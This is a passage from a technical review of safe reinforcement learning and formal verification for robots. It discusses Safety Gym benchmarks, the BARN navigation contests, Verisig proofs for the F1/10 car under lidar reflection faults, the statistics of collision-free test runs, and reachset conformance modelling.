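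In practice, even the average cost is hard to control. Over the 18 Safety Gym environments with constraints, the Lagrangian version of PPO removed 97% of plain PPO's excess cost but achieved only 24% of plain PPO's reward. With the Doggo robot, it achieved no reward. CPO, which is designed to enforce the limit at every update, achieved 78% of plain PPO's reward but removed only about 40% of the excess cost.

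*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the collection and added two robots (an ant and a racing car), camera input and tasks for several agents. The table shows its results for the easier goal task. Reward is relative to plain PPO, and the budget is again 25. TRPO is another standard learning algorithm.

| Algorithm | Point: reward | Point: average cost | Car: reward | Car: average cost |
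|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 100% | 48 | 100% | 60 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 47% | 38 | 43% | 10 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 72% | 23 | 82% | 27 |
| RCPO | 53% | 25 | 55% | 22 |
| CPO | 78% | 28 | 78% | 41 |

Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms on single robots. On the goal task, no algorithm stayed within the budget with all five robots. Across their 20 navigation tasks, 87 of the 160 combinations of algorithm and task ended over budget. On the button task with the racing car, all eight algorithms exceeded the budget and earned almost no reward.

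### Adding a proof

The cost signal is enough to mark a run as safe afterwards, but a proof of safety needs information that these algorithms don't use. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a safeguard that corrects the policy's commands. The safeguard uses a safety index, a function of the system's state that serves the same purpose as a control barrier function. It evaluates commands by running them through a simulator, so it doesn't need written equations of motion. The paper proves that a safe command exists in every state and that the robot, once in the safe set, never leaves it.

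In Safety Gym, agents with the safeguard had zero violations and earned 95% (± 9%) of the reward of leading cost-based methods. This is much safer than any budget of 25 requires, with little or no loss of reward. The comparison is uneven, though, because the safeguard can test a command before the robot executes it, while a cost-based method must learn from the consequences. Safety Gym's physics engine can compute the outcome of a command exactly, but for a robot in a building, the proof depends on how well the simulator matches the building and the robot. The paper leaves learned simulators with errors, and anything beyond two-dimensional collision avoidance, to future work.

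ProSh, the shield with a learned backup critic, doesn't need a simulator for its checks, but its guarantee covers only the average cost. Marchesini and colleagues write that it is unclear how to give guarantees for any safe learning method without a model, including constrained learning and their own violation penalty.

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) gives controllers a model of the environment, including the equations of motion and the constraints. Researchers can also add repeatable disturbances to the commands, the measurements and the robot's inertia. They can therefore use the same task to compare controllers that need a model with ones that learn by trial and error.

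### The BARN worlds

Results in Safety Gym are hard to check on hardware, because its robots and hazards have no exact physical counterparts. The BARN (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) worlds use a simulated Jackal, the robot He and colleagues used in their physical trials. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained policies in these worlds and judged them on safety, coping with incomplete sensor information, learning from limited data, and performance in new surroundings.

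The robot has 80 seconds to cross an obstacle field without a collision. A program generates each of the 300 static fields on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each 15 centimetres wide. It fills 15% to 30% of the cells at random, then repeatedly fills gaps that are mostly surrounded and clears isolated cells to make the obstacles look more realistic, according to Xu and colleagues. It discards fields with no way through. Another 200 worlds contain moving boxes or walls. The lidar's 720 beams are about three millimetres apart at half a metre, so a table leg can't fit between them as it can between the Turtlebot's seven.

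The table gives success rates on 50 static fields not used in training, and the results of nine physical runs, three on each of three courses. DWA is a classical planner that uses no learning.

| Controller | Success in simulation | Average length of failed runs | Physical successes out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard policy, 50 training fields | 65% | 8 s | 2 |
| Standard policy, 250 training fields | 74% | not reported | 9 |
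| Policy with a separate collision cost | 74% | 16 s | 6 |
| Policy with memory (transformer) | 68% | not reported | 7 |
| Planning with a learned motion model | 70% | 56 s | 6 |
| DWA | 82% | 63 s | 8 |

Xu and colleagues use the length of failed runs as a measure of safety, on the grounds that a robot that can't reach the goal should at least avoid a collision for as long as possible. Running out of time also counts as a failure, however, so a robot that never moved would get the best possible value. The planner with a learned model took 25 seconds on average when it succeeded and 56 when it failed, which suggests that many of its failures were timeouts. (For DWA, the text of the paper gives 88.6 seconds instead of 63, but no failed run can last longer than 80.)

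The policy with a separate cost is also less constrained than its name, "Lagrangian method", suggests. Xu and colleagues chose the weight λ by search and kept it fixed during training, so the limit on the cost does not affect which policy is best. The method therefore amounts to a tuned collision penalty. They conclude that this method and planning both improve safety, but that classical navigation remains safest, although it takes much longer to reach the goal.

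Training on more fields also raised success on unseen fields, from 43% with five training fields to 74% with 250. Memory, which complicates verification, made little difference on static fields in simulation, but it raised success from 67% to 82% among moving walls, where the robot has to judge when to pass.

Nine physical runs each are too few to rank most of these controllers. One succeeded in all nine runs and another in six. If the two were equally reliable, one of them would still have all three failures in about one in five such comparisons. The gap between the controller with two successes and the one with nine is too large to attribute to chance, yet they were only nine percentage points apart in simulation.

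### Physical BARN contests

Since 2022, an annual contest has let teams run their own software on the BARN worlds and then on a real Jackal. Xiao, Xu and colleagues, in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, report on the fifth contest, which took place in Vienna in June 2026. In the simulation round, every team's software made ten runs on each of 50 unseen fields. The score for one run is

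OT / AT if the robot reaches the goal without a collision, and 0 otherwise,

where AT is the time the robot took and OT the time it would need at its top speed of two metres per second. The rules limit the ratio to between 1/8 and 1/2. The winner, IN2BOT, averaged 0.4975, so it can have failed at most two of its 500 runs.

For the finals, the organisers built three courses from cardboard boxes, with only a few centimetres of clearance around the robot. Each team had one run per course without adjusting its software, then five more with adjustments allowed. The official result counts at most three successes per course.

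| Team | Simulation score | Physical runs completed | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 0.4975 | 7 of 18 | 7 of 9 |
| EW-Glab | 0.4880 | 7 of 18 | 5 of 9 |
| Team Robo | 0.4515 | 3 of 18 | 3 of 9 |
| UFAM + INDT | 0.4814 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 9 |

Only one of the 12 runs without adjustment succeeded. The physical courses were harder than in earlier years, and not every failure was a collision. Wireless interference kept EW-Glab from connecting to its robot for most of its time on the third course. Even so, the winner failed in more than half of its physical runs after a nearly perfect record in simulation. The team in third place after the simulation round withdrew because it couldn't get its software working on the real robot.

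None of the finalists in 2025 or 2026 used machine learning. Xiao and colleagues argue that such tight spaces favour classical systems, which people can more easily check, debug and adjust. That may be true, but the finals didn't test it. In their report on the 2025 contest, Xiao and colleagues note that a system based on imitation learning won in 2024. Its successor, trained by reinforcement learning, came fourth in the 2025 simulation round and missed the finals because a team member was ill.

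The two reports describe six winning systems but include no proof of collision avoidance for any of them. IN2BOT's software stops forward motion when an obstacle enters a speed-dependent zone in front of the robot. The University of Virginia's team had used a control barrier function in earlier work but left it out in 2025. Its robot clipped corners, which the team took as a sign that it needed more safety measures.

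### Failures that no property covers

The contests exposed faults that verifying the policy alone would miss. On one course in 2025, some robots took a route from which they couldn't see certain obstacles, so their maps showed a dead end as open. When they later reached a narrow passage, their planners sent them back to the dead end, where they got stuck. Xiao and colleagues suspect that a bug in handling sensor input caused one team's failures, and that sensor noise combined with sparse sampling caused another's. Someone could write a property for each fault, but probably only after seeing it happen.

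A collision count depends on a definition of failure, just as a proof does. In the 2025 competition, touching a box counted as a collision only if the box moved. The winning robot grazed boxes in two of its five successful runs on the first course, and those two runs might well have counted as failures if it had grazed people instead.

### What collision-free runs can establish

Suppose a robot completes n independent runs without a collision. If it collides with probability p in each run, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

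p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table's last column shows how likely the tests are to reveal a fault that causes a collision in one run in 1,000.

| Runs without a collision | Upper bound on collision probability | Chance of revealing a 1-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 1% |
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
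| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | nearly 100% |

A hundred collision-free runs are therefore consistent with a collision probability of 3%, and the nine successful runs of Xu and colleagues' best policy with a probability of 28%.

These bounds apply to deployment only if the test runs and real trips come from the same mix of rooms, obstacles and conditions. Generalisation bounds for new environments need a similar condition. If 5% of a robot's real trips involve something absent from the tests, such as a glass door, the robot might collide on every one of those trips. After 100 collision-free test runs, the overall collision probability could then be as high as 8%.

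The runs also have to be independent. The 500 simulated BARN runs cover only 50 fields, and a robot that fails on a certain layout will probably fail there every time. The sample size for estimating how often the robot would fail on new fields is therefore closer to 50, and even a perfect record would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Adjusting the software between runs also invalidates the calculation, because the runs then test different controllers.

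Choosing the best policy after testing has a similar effect. If 100 policies each collide in 3% of runs and each makes 100 test runs, about five of them will finish without a collision by luck. A developer who deploys one of those five can't claim the 3% bound with 95% confidence from the same runs. Testing the chosen policy on a fresh set of runs would fix this.

Rare faults are harder to find, since the number of runs needed grows in proportion to their rarity. For example, Prebet and colleagues' second driving network passed all its test runs behind a braking car, but they then used their verifier to find thousands of states from which the network crashes.

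## The F1/10 car: verified controllers tested in a real hallway

A proof and a collision count are easiest to compare when both concern the same controllers. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to steer the F1/10, an open-source one-tenth-scale race car (also called F1TENTH and now RoboRacer), through a hallway. They tried to prove that the car would never get too close to a wall, then tested the same networks on the real car.

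The F1/10 car is a closed-loop task, like the ARCH-COMP problems. Its network receives lidar distances instead of the car's exact position, so the proof also needs a model of the lidar.

### The car and the lidar model

The car's state consists of its position (x, y), speed v and heading θ. The team used a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel:

ẋ = v cos θ,
ẏ = v sin θ,
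v̇ = −c_a v + c_a c_m (u − c_h),
θ̇ = v tan δ / (l_f + l_r).

The network chooses the steering angle δ, between −15 and 15 degrees, ten times per second. The throttle u stays at 16. The team obtained c_a = 1.633, c_m = 0.2 and c_h = 4 from measurements on the car. The distances l_f and l_r from the centre of mass to the front and rear are 0.225 metres each. The top speed is therefore c_m (u − c_h) = 2.4 metres per second, at which the car covers 24 centimetres between decisions. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.45 / tan 15°, or 1.68 metres, which is more than the hallway's width of 1.5 metres, so the car can't make up for a late turn by steering harder.

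Beam i leaves the car at an angle α_i to its heading, so its direction in the hallway is φ_i = θ + α_i. Zero degrees points at the wall at the end of the hallway, and positive angles point to the left. At a right-hand corner, a beam can hit any of four walls: the left, front and right walls of the current hallway, or the near wall of the next one. If d_left, d_front, d_right and d_near are the shortest distances to these walls, the reading is

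d_right / cos(90° + φ_i) if φ_i ≤ θ_r,
d_near / cos(180° + φ_i) if θ_r < φ_i ≤ −90°,
d_front / cos φ_i if −90° < φ_i ≤ θ_l,
d_left / cos(90° − φ_i) if φ_i > θ_l,

where θ_l and θ_r are the directions of the left and right corners. (The paper prints the front-wall distance in the last line, evidently by mistake.) Readings stop at five metres, because the team found their lidar unreliable beyond that.

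When a beam runs almost parallel to a wall, the cosines turn a small uncertainty about the car's heading into a large uncertainty about the network's input. If the wall is 0.75 metres away and the beam is 80 degrees off the perpendicular, the reading is 4.3 metres, and a one-degree error in the heading changes it by 40 to 50 centimetres.

The safety property requires the car to stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway. In that time, the car starts from rest, makes 70 decisions and drives about 15 metres, including one corner. When the car faces a wall, its front takes up 22.5 of the 30 centimetres, which leaves only 7.5 centimetres of clearance.

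### Why more beams make the proof harder

The team trained the networks with two algorithms for continuous actions, DDPG and TD3. DDPG trains one network to choose actions and a second, the critic, to estimate their value. TD3 is a later version that uses two critics to make training more stable. Each step without a crash earned 10 points, minus a penalty for sharp steering outside the turns, and a crash lost 100 points. The team added the penalty to produce smooth controllers that are easier to verify. Each network has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units.

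The team's verification tool, Verisig, accepts only networks with smooth units such as tanh, which it can rewrite as solutions of differential equations. Verisig can then treat the network as part of the moving system, and another tool, Flow*, computes reachable sets for the combined system. Flow* describes each set using polynomials and an interval for the remaining error. The team could not express the lidar model in any of the other tools available at the time.

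If the computed set of positions is wide enough, a beam could hit either the left wall or the front wall. The two cases have different formulas, so the tool has to follow two versions of the path. Each version may split again at the next decision. With m such beams, a single step can produce up to 2^m versions, although geometry rules out many of them because neighbouring beams pass a corner in order. More beams also give the network more readings to combine, each with its own error.

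The team cut the starting range into 40 pieces of 0.5 centimetres and verified each separately to keep the sets narrow. If this failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres. Seven of the twelve controllers with 21 lidar beams passed. Verifying a piece took between one and two and a half hours on average, with about a tenth of that time spent on the network and the rest on the models of the car and the lidar.

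One controller with 41 beams almost passed. Of its 100 pieces, 98 finished, in an average of 3.3 hours each, but the other two were still running after 24 hours, so the proof is incomplete. A larger network with 41 beams and both networks with 61 beams failed. The real lidar has 1,081 beams, so Verisig's limit was about 4% of a full scan.

### The physical runs

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the model but also had reflective surfaces. The team gave each of the twelve 21-beam controllers ten seven-second runs with most of these surfaces covered, then repeated the runs with the surfaces uncovered. The study reports the outcome for every controller, which the Turtlebot study did not do for its physical trials. The table lists these outcomes next to the verification results.

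| Controller | Proof | Safe runs out of 10, covered | Safe runs out of 10, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 1 | yes, 0.2 cm pieces | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 2 | yes, 0.2 cm pieces | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 3 | no, out of time | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 1 | no, out of time | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 2 | no, out of time | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 3 | no, out of time | 9 | 0 |
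| TD3, 64 units, no. 1 | yes, 0.5 cm pieces | 8 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 2 | yes, 0.5 cm pieces | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 3 | yes, 0.5 cm pieces | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 1 | yes, 0.5 cm pieces | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 2 | yes, 0.5 cm pieces | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 3 | no, the tool crashed | 9 | 9 |

In total, 109 of 120 runs were safe with the surfaces covered and 76 of 120 with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is less strict than the 0.3-metre rule in the proof.

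Ivanov and colleagues conclude that in the covered hallway the verification result is "strongly correlated with safe performance". This can't mean that verified controllers did better than unverified ones, because they hardly did:

| Group | Controllers | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, DDPG | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Verified, TD3 | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| All verified | 7 | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
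| Not verified, DDPG | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Not verified, TD3 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All not verified | 5 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

The verified and unverified controllers were practically equal when the surfaces were covered. With the surfaces uncovered, the verified controllers look slightly better, but only because five of the seven were trained with TD3. Among the DDPG controllers, the verified ones were safe in 10% of runs and the unverified ones in 50%.

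The claim is more reasonable if it means that a car usually behaves as the model predicts in a hallway that fits the lidar model. That is still much weaker than the proof's guarantee. In the model, none of the seven verified controllers can hit a wall from the verified starting positions, yet on the real car they crashed six times in 70 runs. The team attributes the crashes to lidar faults that they couldn't fully eliminate, and shows one scan with such faults.

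The training algorithm was a much better predictor of safety. With the surfaces uncovered, TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs, about the same as with them covered, while DDPG controllers were safe in 22 of 60. Every TD3 controller did better than every DDPG controller. If the algorithm made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 924 cases, so the result is unlikely to be luck, even with so few controllers.

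As in the NAV problem, a controller that reacts sharply to small changes in its input needs smaller pieces to be verified. The team suggests that this sensitivity might also make the controller unreliable on the real car. The results partly fit this. Controllers verified with 0.5-centimetre pieces were safe in 45 of 50 uncovered runs, while those that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces were safe in 2 of 20. But the four DDPG controllers that failed verification even with the smallest pieces were safe in half their runs, and they should have been the worst if the suggestion were right. All the controllers verified with large pieces were also trained with TD3, so the study can't separate the effect of piece size from that of the algorithm.

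Ten runs are too few to estimate a single controller's success rate precisely. A controller with nine safe runs out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to over 99%. There is enough data to compare TD3 with DDPG, but not to compare individual TD3 controllers.

### Beams that report open space

In the lidar model, every beam returns the distance to the first wall it hits. A real beam can bounce off a shiny surface and never return to the sensor, and the lidar then reports that direction as free. A metal door less than a metre away may appear as a gap at least five metres deep. Several such beams next to each other can look like the start of a new hallway, and a network trained in bare hallways may steer into the door.

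This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only readings that the lidar model can produce. A reflected beam can be off by almost its entire range, far more than the small sensor errors that robustness checks usually cover. He and colleagues, for example, allowed each input to be off by 0.01 when they checked their Jackal policy.

Ivanov and colleagues tested this explanation by removing five beams at random around the corner in simulation. They report results for four controllers:

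| Controller | Safe in simulation with missing beams | Safe in the uncovered hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The order is the same in both columns, which is good evidence that missing beams caused most of the crashes. However, the team chose the simulated fault pattern after looking at scans that had led to crashes, so the simulation is not an independent prediction. They also tried to train a controller that tolerates such faults, but neither algorithm produced one.

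### Learning the faults from recorded scans

Dropping lidar beams at random is a crude model of reflections, because real reflections depend on where the car is and which surface the beam hits. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022), Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues used the scans from the 2019 runs to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces artificial lidar scans for a given position. They then trained six new controllers with DDPG and TD3, and simulated 50,000 runs for each controller with each of three lidar models: the original model with slight noise, one that lost five random beams for the whole run, and the GAN.

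The score for each run is how far, in centimetres, the car went past the permitted distance to the wall, and it is negative if the car stayed clear of the limit. For each controller, the table gives the score that 90% of runs do not exceed. A value of −9.1 means the car stayed at least 9.1 centimetres clear of the limit in 90% of runs.

| Controller | Original model | Five beams missing | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
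| 1 (DDPG) | −9.1 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| 2 (TD3) | −5.9 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 3 (DDPG) | −3.7 | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| 4 (DDPG) | −9.1 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| 5 (TD3) | −6.7 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| 6 (TD3) | −5.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

Every controller was safe by this measure with the original lidar model and unsafe with either kind of fault. Controller 1 had the best result on the original model and the worst on the GAN, while controller 6 went from second worst to best. A developer who chose a controller by its margin on the original model could therefore easily pick a bad one for the real hallway. The three TD3 controllers did better than the three DDPG controllers on the GAN, as they had on the real car in 2019.

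The GAN imitates the real lidar more closely than the other two models do. On the straight part of the hallway, all six controllers gave steering commands closer to those for real scans when they used the GAN's scans than when they used the other models' scans. Controller 5's commands still differed noticeably from those for real scans, and none of the six controllers drove the physical car in this study.

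Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, went further and included learned faults in a proof. They argue that a generative network is unsuitable for modelling reflections. Its output changes continuously, so a network that can produce both "wall at one metre" and "no wall" would also produce every distance in between, and the verifier would have to consider these readings although they never occur. They instead trained a classifier to predict which of the 21 beams are faulty at each position and heading, and the model sets those beams to the maximum range.

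The training data came from 115 of the 2019 runs. Since these recordings contain only lidar scans, the team had to estimate the car's position afterwards. They also trained a denoiser, a second network that turns faulty scans into clean ones before the controller receives them.

With this setup they verified one controller, the second TD3 network with 64 units, for the same kind of right-hand turn and a 20-centimetre starting range. The proof had 8,236 pieces that took an average of three hours each, which adds up to almost three years on a single processor. The 2019 proof for the same controller would take about four days on a single processor. Each piece split into seven branches on average, partly because the classifier's output for a beam was often uncertain.

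This is an advance because the proof covers faults that had made the real car crash, but the proof depends on how accurate the fault model is. The classifier used in the proof got every beam right in 87% of scans. Larger classifiers reached 98% and 100%, but the team wanted the largest one that Verisig could handle. These figures come from the training data, because there were too few runs to set some aside for testing. In simulation without the denoiser, the fault model reproduced the crash rates of most controllers fairly well, but one DDPG controller that had been safe in 40% of real runs was safe in 88% of simulated ones.

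The classifier also predicts the same faults whenever the car has the same position, heading and clean scan. If somebody opens a metal door or parks a trolley in the hallway, the faults change and the proof no longer applies.

Waite and colleagues left physical tests of the denoiser to future work. The controller they verified would not have been a demanding test anyway, because it had already completed nine of ten runs in the uncovered hallway without a denoiser. It would be more informative to try the denoiser on the first DDPG controller, which had a proof in 2019 and crashed in all ten uncovered runs. (The 2023 paper describes all twelve controllers as verified in 2019, but the original results list only seven.)

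### Later work on the same car

Later proofs for this car have mostly stayed at 21 lidar beams, but a network that doesn't have to be verified can use many more. Mammadov (2023), in *End-to-End Lidar-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, trained a policy that takes 2,155 lidar readings as input, about 50 times as many as Verisig could handle. It trained on about 500 simulated tracks with random obstacles, sensor noise and delays. The policy drove the physical car without further adjustment and avoided most obstacles, but it sometimes swung from side to side, which Mammadov attributes to differences between simulated and real noise. It also usually crashed where the scan did not show which way the track went. The paper gives no crash counts, so there is no way to compare the policy's reliability with that of the 2019 controllers.

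The proof doesn't have to follow every beam if a network first estimates the car's position and the error in that estimate is bounded. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) took this approach to the same hallway turn in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. Their controller, which isn't learned, steers fully left or fully right depending on which side of the intended path the car seems to be. They measured the estimation error in 2,000 simulated runs and derived bounds that should hold throughout a new run with 95% probability. Errors were largest near the corner, so they divided the floor into regions with separate bounds.

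Whenever the estimate could fall on either side of the path, the proof splits into two branches. The team merged similar branches to keep their number manageable, which made the computed sets larger. With at most 25 branches, the proof took 49 hours and guaranteed a distance of 9 centimetres from the walls. With 100 branches, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 21 centimetres. Allowing up to 500 branches didn't improve the distance. Even 21 centimetres is less than the 30 in the original property. If the distance is measured from the car's centre, as in the 2019 model, a car facing the wall at 21 centimetres would be touching it. The 95% also applies only to runs like the simulated ones. Reflections that the simulator doesn't produce could make the error larger than the bound.

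*Case Study* suggested splitting the track into segments so that no single proof has to follow a long path. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyses a simulated F1/10 car one segment at a time. It assumes that the controller always has correct information about which segment the car is in, although a reflected beam could make a straight wall look like a corner.

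*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) includes camera-based lane following by a physical F1/10 car in a miniature city. The controller first learns to imitate a conventional one, and the method uses a network, adapted to this car, that generates camera images. This network has the same role as the GAN for the lidar, so a guarantee that depends on it is only as reliable as its images are realistic.

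Another way to handle lidar faults is to accept that they will happen and warn of a crash in time. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, built a monitor to do this for a DDPG controller from the 2019 study. The monitor predicts the car's next five positions from its last five and raises an alarm if the car might come within 0.3 metres of a wall. The required safety margin grows after large prediction errors and shrinks after accurate predictions.

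In simulation with five beams missing, the plain prediction caught 48% of the violations. The adjustable margin raised this to 56%, and retraining the predictor on runs with missing beams raised it to 94%. False alarms also increased, from almost none with the plain prediction to about a quarter of all alarms. Warnings came 4.75 steps ahead on average, which is just under half a second at ten steps per second. At top speed, the car travels more than a metre in that time. That may be enough to brake, but the study doesn't test any reaction to the alarm. The monitor also needs the car's exact position and the map, a demanding requirement when the fault is in the sensor that normally helps to supply the position.

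Recent shields for the car also work with positions or distances instead of raw beams. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests a learned safety filter in 1,000 simulated races against other cars. The filter kept the car safe in 98.0% of races, leaving one race in fifty unsafe. It was about as safe as a filter that only avoids collisions, but allowed almost ten overtakes per race instead of one. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains a filter for a physical car with the size of the disturbance as an extra input, so the same filter can handle different levels of uncertainty.

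*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) also combines a proof with physical driving. Its certificate is the same kind as those in the cersyve problems and takes four inputs: the car's distance from its planned path, its heading error, and the free space to the left and right. If the next state would leave the certified set, the shield replaces the steering command with one from a simple backup controller, which steers towards the middle of the free space. With so few inputs, the final verification took about nine seconds.

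In a realistic simulator with obstacles, steering delay and sensor errors, a conventional path-following controller crashed in all five runs without the shield and in none of the five with it. The team then drove the physical car on a circuit they hadn't used before, where it passed six obstacles without a collision. Five crash-free simulated runs are compatible with a crash probability of up to 45%, and the physical test appears to consist of only a few runs.

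It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the certificate. The backup controller is proven to keep the car in the safe set, but on its own it crashed in four of the five simulated runs. The verified model assumes that the free space on each side never changes, which can't be true when the car approaches an obstacle. If the car is about to leave the certified set anyway, the shield brakes, but braking isn't part of the verified model. The certificate also assumes that the free space it is given as input is correct. If a reflected beam makes a wall look like open space, the shield will let the car steer into it, as the 2019 networks did.

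## Methods that include the difference between model and robot in the guarantee

The proofs for the F1/10 car did not keep the real car safe because its lidar behaved differently from the modelled one. One remedy is to measure how far a robot differs from its model, then prove safety for a model that allows for the difference. Whether this works depends on which of the proof's assumptions is wrong.

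### Six assumptions behind a proof

| Assumption | Benchmarks that take it for granted | Benchmarks that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings match the sensor model | Turtlebot queries, ARCH-COMP, grid worlds | F1/10 hallway, physical BARN courses |
| The robot moves as the equations predict | NAV, docking, grid worlds with known slip probabilities | drone boat in waves, physical BARN courses |
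| Commands take effect without extra delay | ARCH-COMP, grid worlds | F1/10 simulator with steering delay, physical runs |
| The robot knows its position | NAV, grid worlds, most barrier functions | F1/10 proof with an estimated position, physical runs |
| People and vehicles move within known limits | Turtlebot queries and NAV (nothing moves), VerticalCAS (fixed pilot responses) | BARN worlds with moving boxes and walls |
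| The written property covers every accident that matters | all proofs and shields | Safety Gym and BARN, which count collisions |

A physical run tests all six assumptions at once, but a crash alone doesn't show which one failed. Simulated tests can change one thing at a time, which makes the cause clear, but they only cover causes that someone has programmed into the simulator.

Small sensor errors are the easiest to include, because a verifier can widen each input range by a few centimetres. This works for what Waite and colleagues call benign noise, such as blur in a camera image, which changes little when the robot moves slightly. They class reflected lidar beams, which appear and disappear abruptly, as adversarial noise. An input range wide enough to include these beams would cover most of the lidar's possible readings, and few policies would be safe for all of them.

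The choice of data can introduce assumptions about people. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) predicts regions that a person's body will stay inside while working next to a robot. Their median volume is 7.6 times smaller than that of regions based only on the top speed in the safety standard ISO 13855, and the person left the predicted region in 0.016% of cases. However, the test data excluded every movement faster than the standard's limit, so the 0.016% figure doesn't cover cases such as someone stumbling and throwing out an arm.

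The last assumption is different from the others, because measuring the robot more carefully can't supply a property that nobody wrote.

### Conformance: a model that contains every recording

ARCH-COMP problems specify the range of disturbances for reachability analysis, but for a physical robot, someone has to find that range. Marzari and colleagues' survey describes multi-step reachability for motion that is known or "can be conservatively approximated". Conformance is a way to check against data whether an approximation is conservative.

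The version used by Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, is called reachset conformance. Engineers record a series of test cases. For case m, they know the commands and the starting state, and they measure the output y_m(t), such as a position, over time. From the same commands and starting state, they compute the set R_m(t) of all outputs the model allows at time t. The model is reachset conformant if

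for every m and every t: y_m(t) ∈ R_m(t).

If a recording falls outside its set, the engineers enlarge the disturbance range until the set contains it. They look for the smallest range that works, since a huge one would contain every recording but make almost any proof fail. They then verify the controller with the model that uses this range.

Take a robot that drives straight at 1 metre per second and brakes. Its model assumes a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, so it should stop within 0.5 metres. To allow for differences, let the true deceleration be anywhere from 1 − W to 1 + W. The engineers record three stops:

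| | Distance after 0.5 s | Distance after 1 s | Smallest W that covers the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.375 m | 0.500 m | – |
| Run 1 | 0.363 m | 0.455 m | 0.1 |
| Run 2 | 0.388 m | 0.550 m | 0.1 |
| Run 3 | 0.400 m | 0.600 m | 0.2 |

W has to be 0.2, so the weakest braking the enlarged model allows is 0.8, and the stopping distance grows to 1 / (2 · 0.8) = 0.625 metres. If the robot starts to brake 0.6 metres from a wall, it is provably safe in the original model but not in the enlarged one. The enlarged model is right, because a robot that brakes as it did in run 3 needs the full 0.625 metres to stop.

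The form of the model matters as much as the amount of data. Suppose the robot brakes at exactly 1 metre per second squared, but only after a delay of 0.05 seconds, during which it doesn't slow down at all. A model without the delay can contain a recording of this braking only if W is 1. But that value also allows brakes that never work, so no stopping distance is long enough. If the model includes the delay, W can be zero and the stopping distance is 0.55 metres.

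Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with a six-joint robot arm. They recorded 33 minutes and 20 seconds of movement and treated each sampling instant as the start of a new test case, which gave 497,880 cases per joint. The most detailed of the six models they compared included the communication delay and the filter that estimates each joint's speed. By their measure, its reachable sets were 10 to 16 times smaller than those of the simplest model. Adding either the delay or the filter alone gave most of that improvement.

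The delay was decisive when they used the models to design controllers. Their procedure designs a controller, runs it on the robot, and checks whether the new recordings still fit the model. If they don't, it adds the new data and starts again. The models without delay had fit all the initial recordings, but the controllers designed from them reacted too strongly and made the real arm unstable. Once the new data was added, these models needed such a large disturbance range that no acceptable controller remained. Liu and colleagues point out that when a model conforms to a robot, results about which states the model can reach also hold for the robot, but results about stability may not.

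A model can fit half an hour of data and still be wrong about what the robot does next, because a new controller can drive the robot into situations that the old one never produced. This seems especially likely for a policy trained by trial and error. The number of test cases also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each case starts four milliseconds after the previous one in the same recordings.

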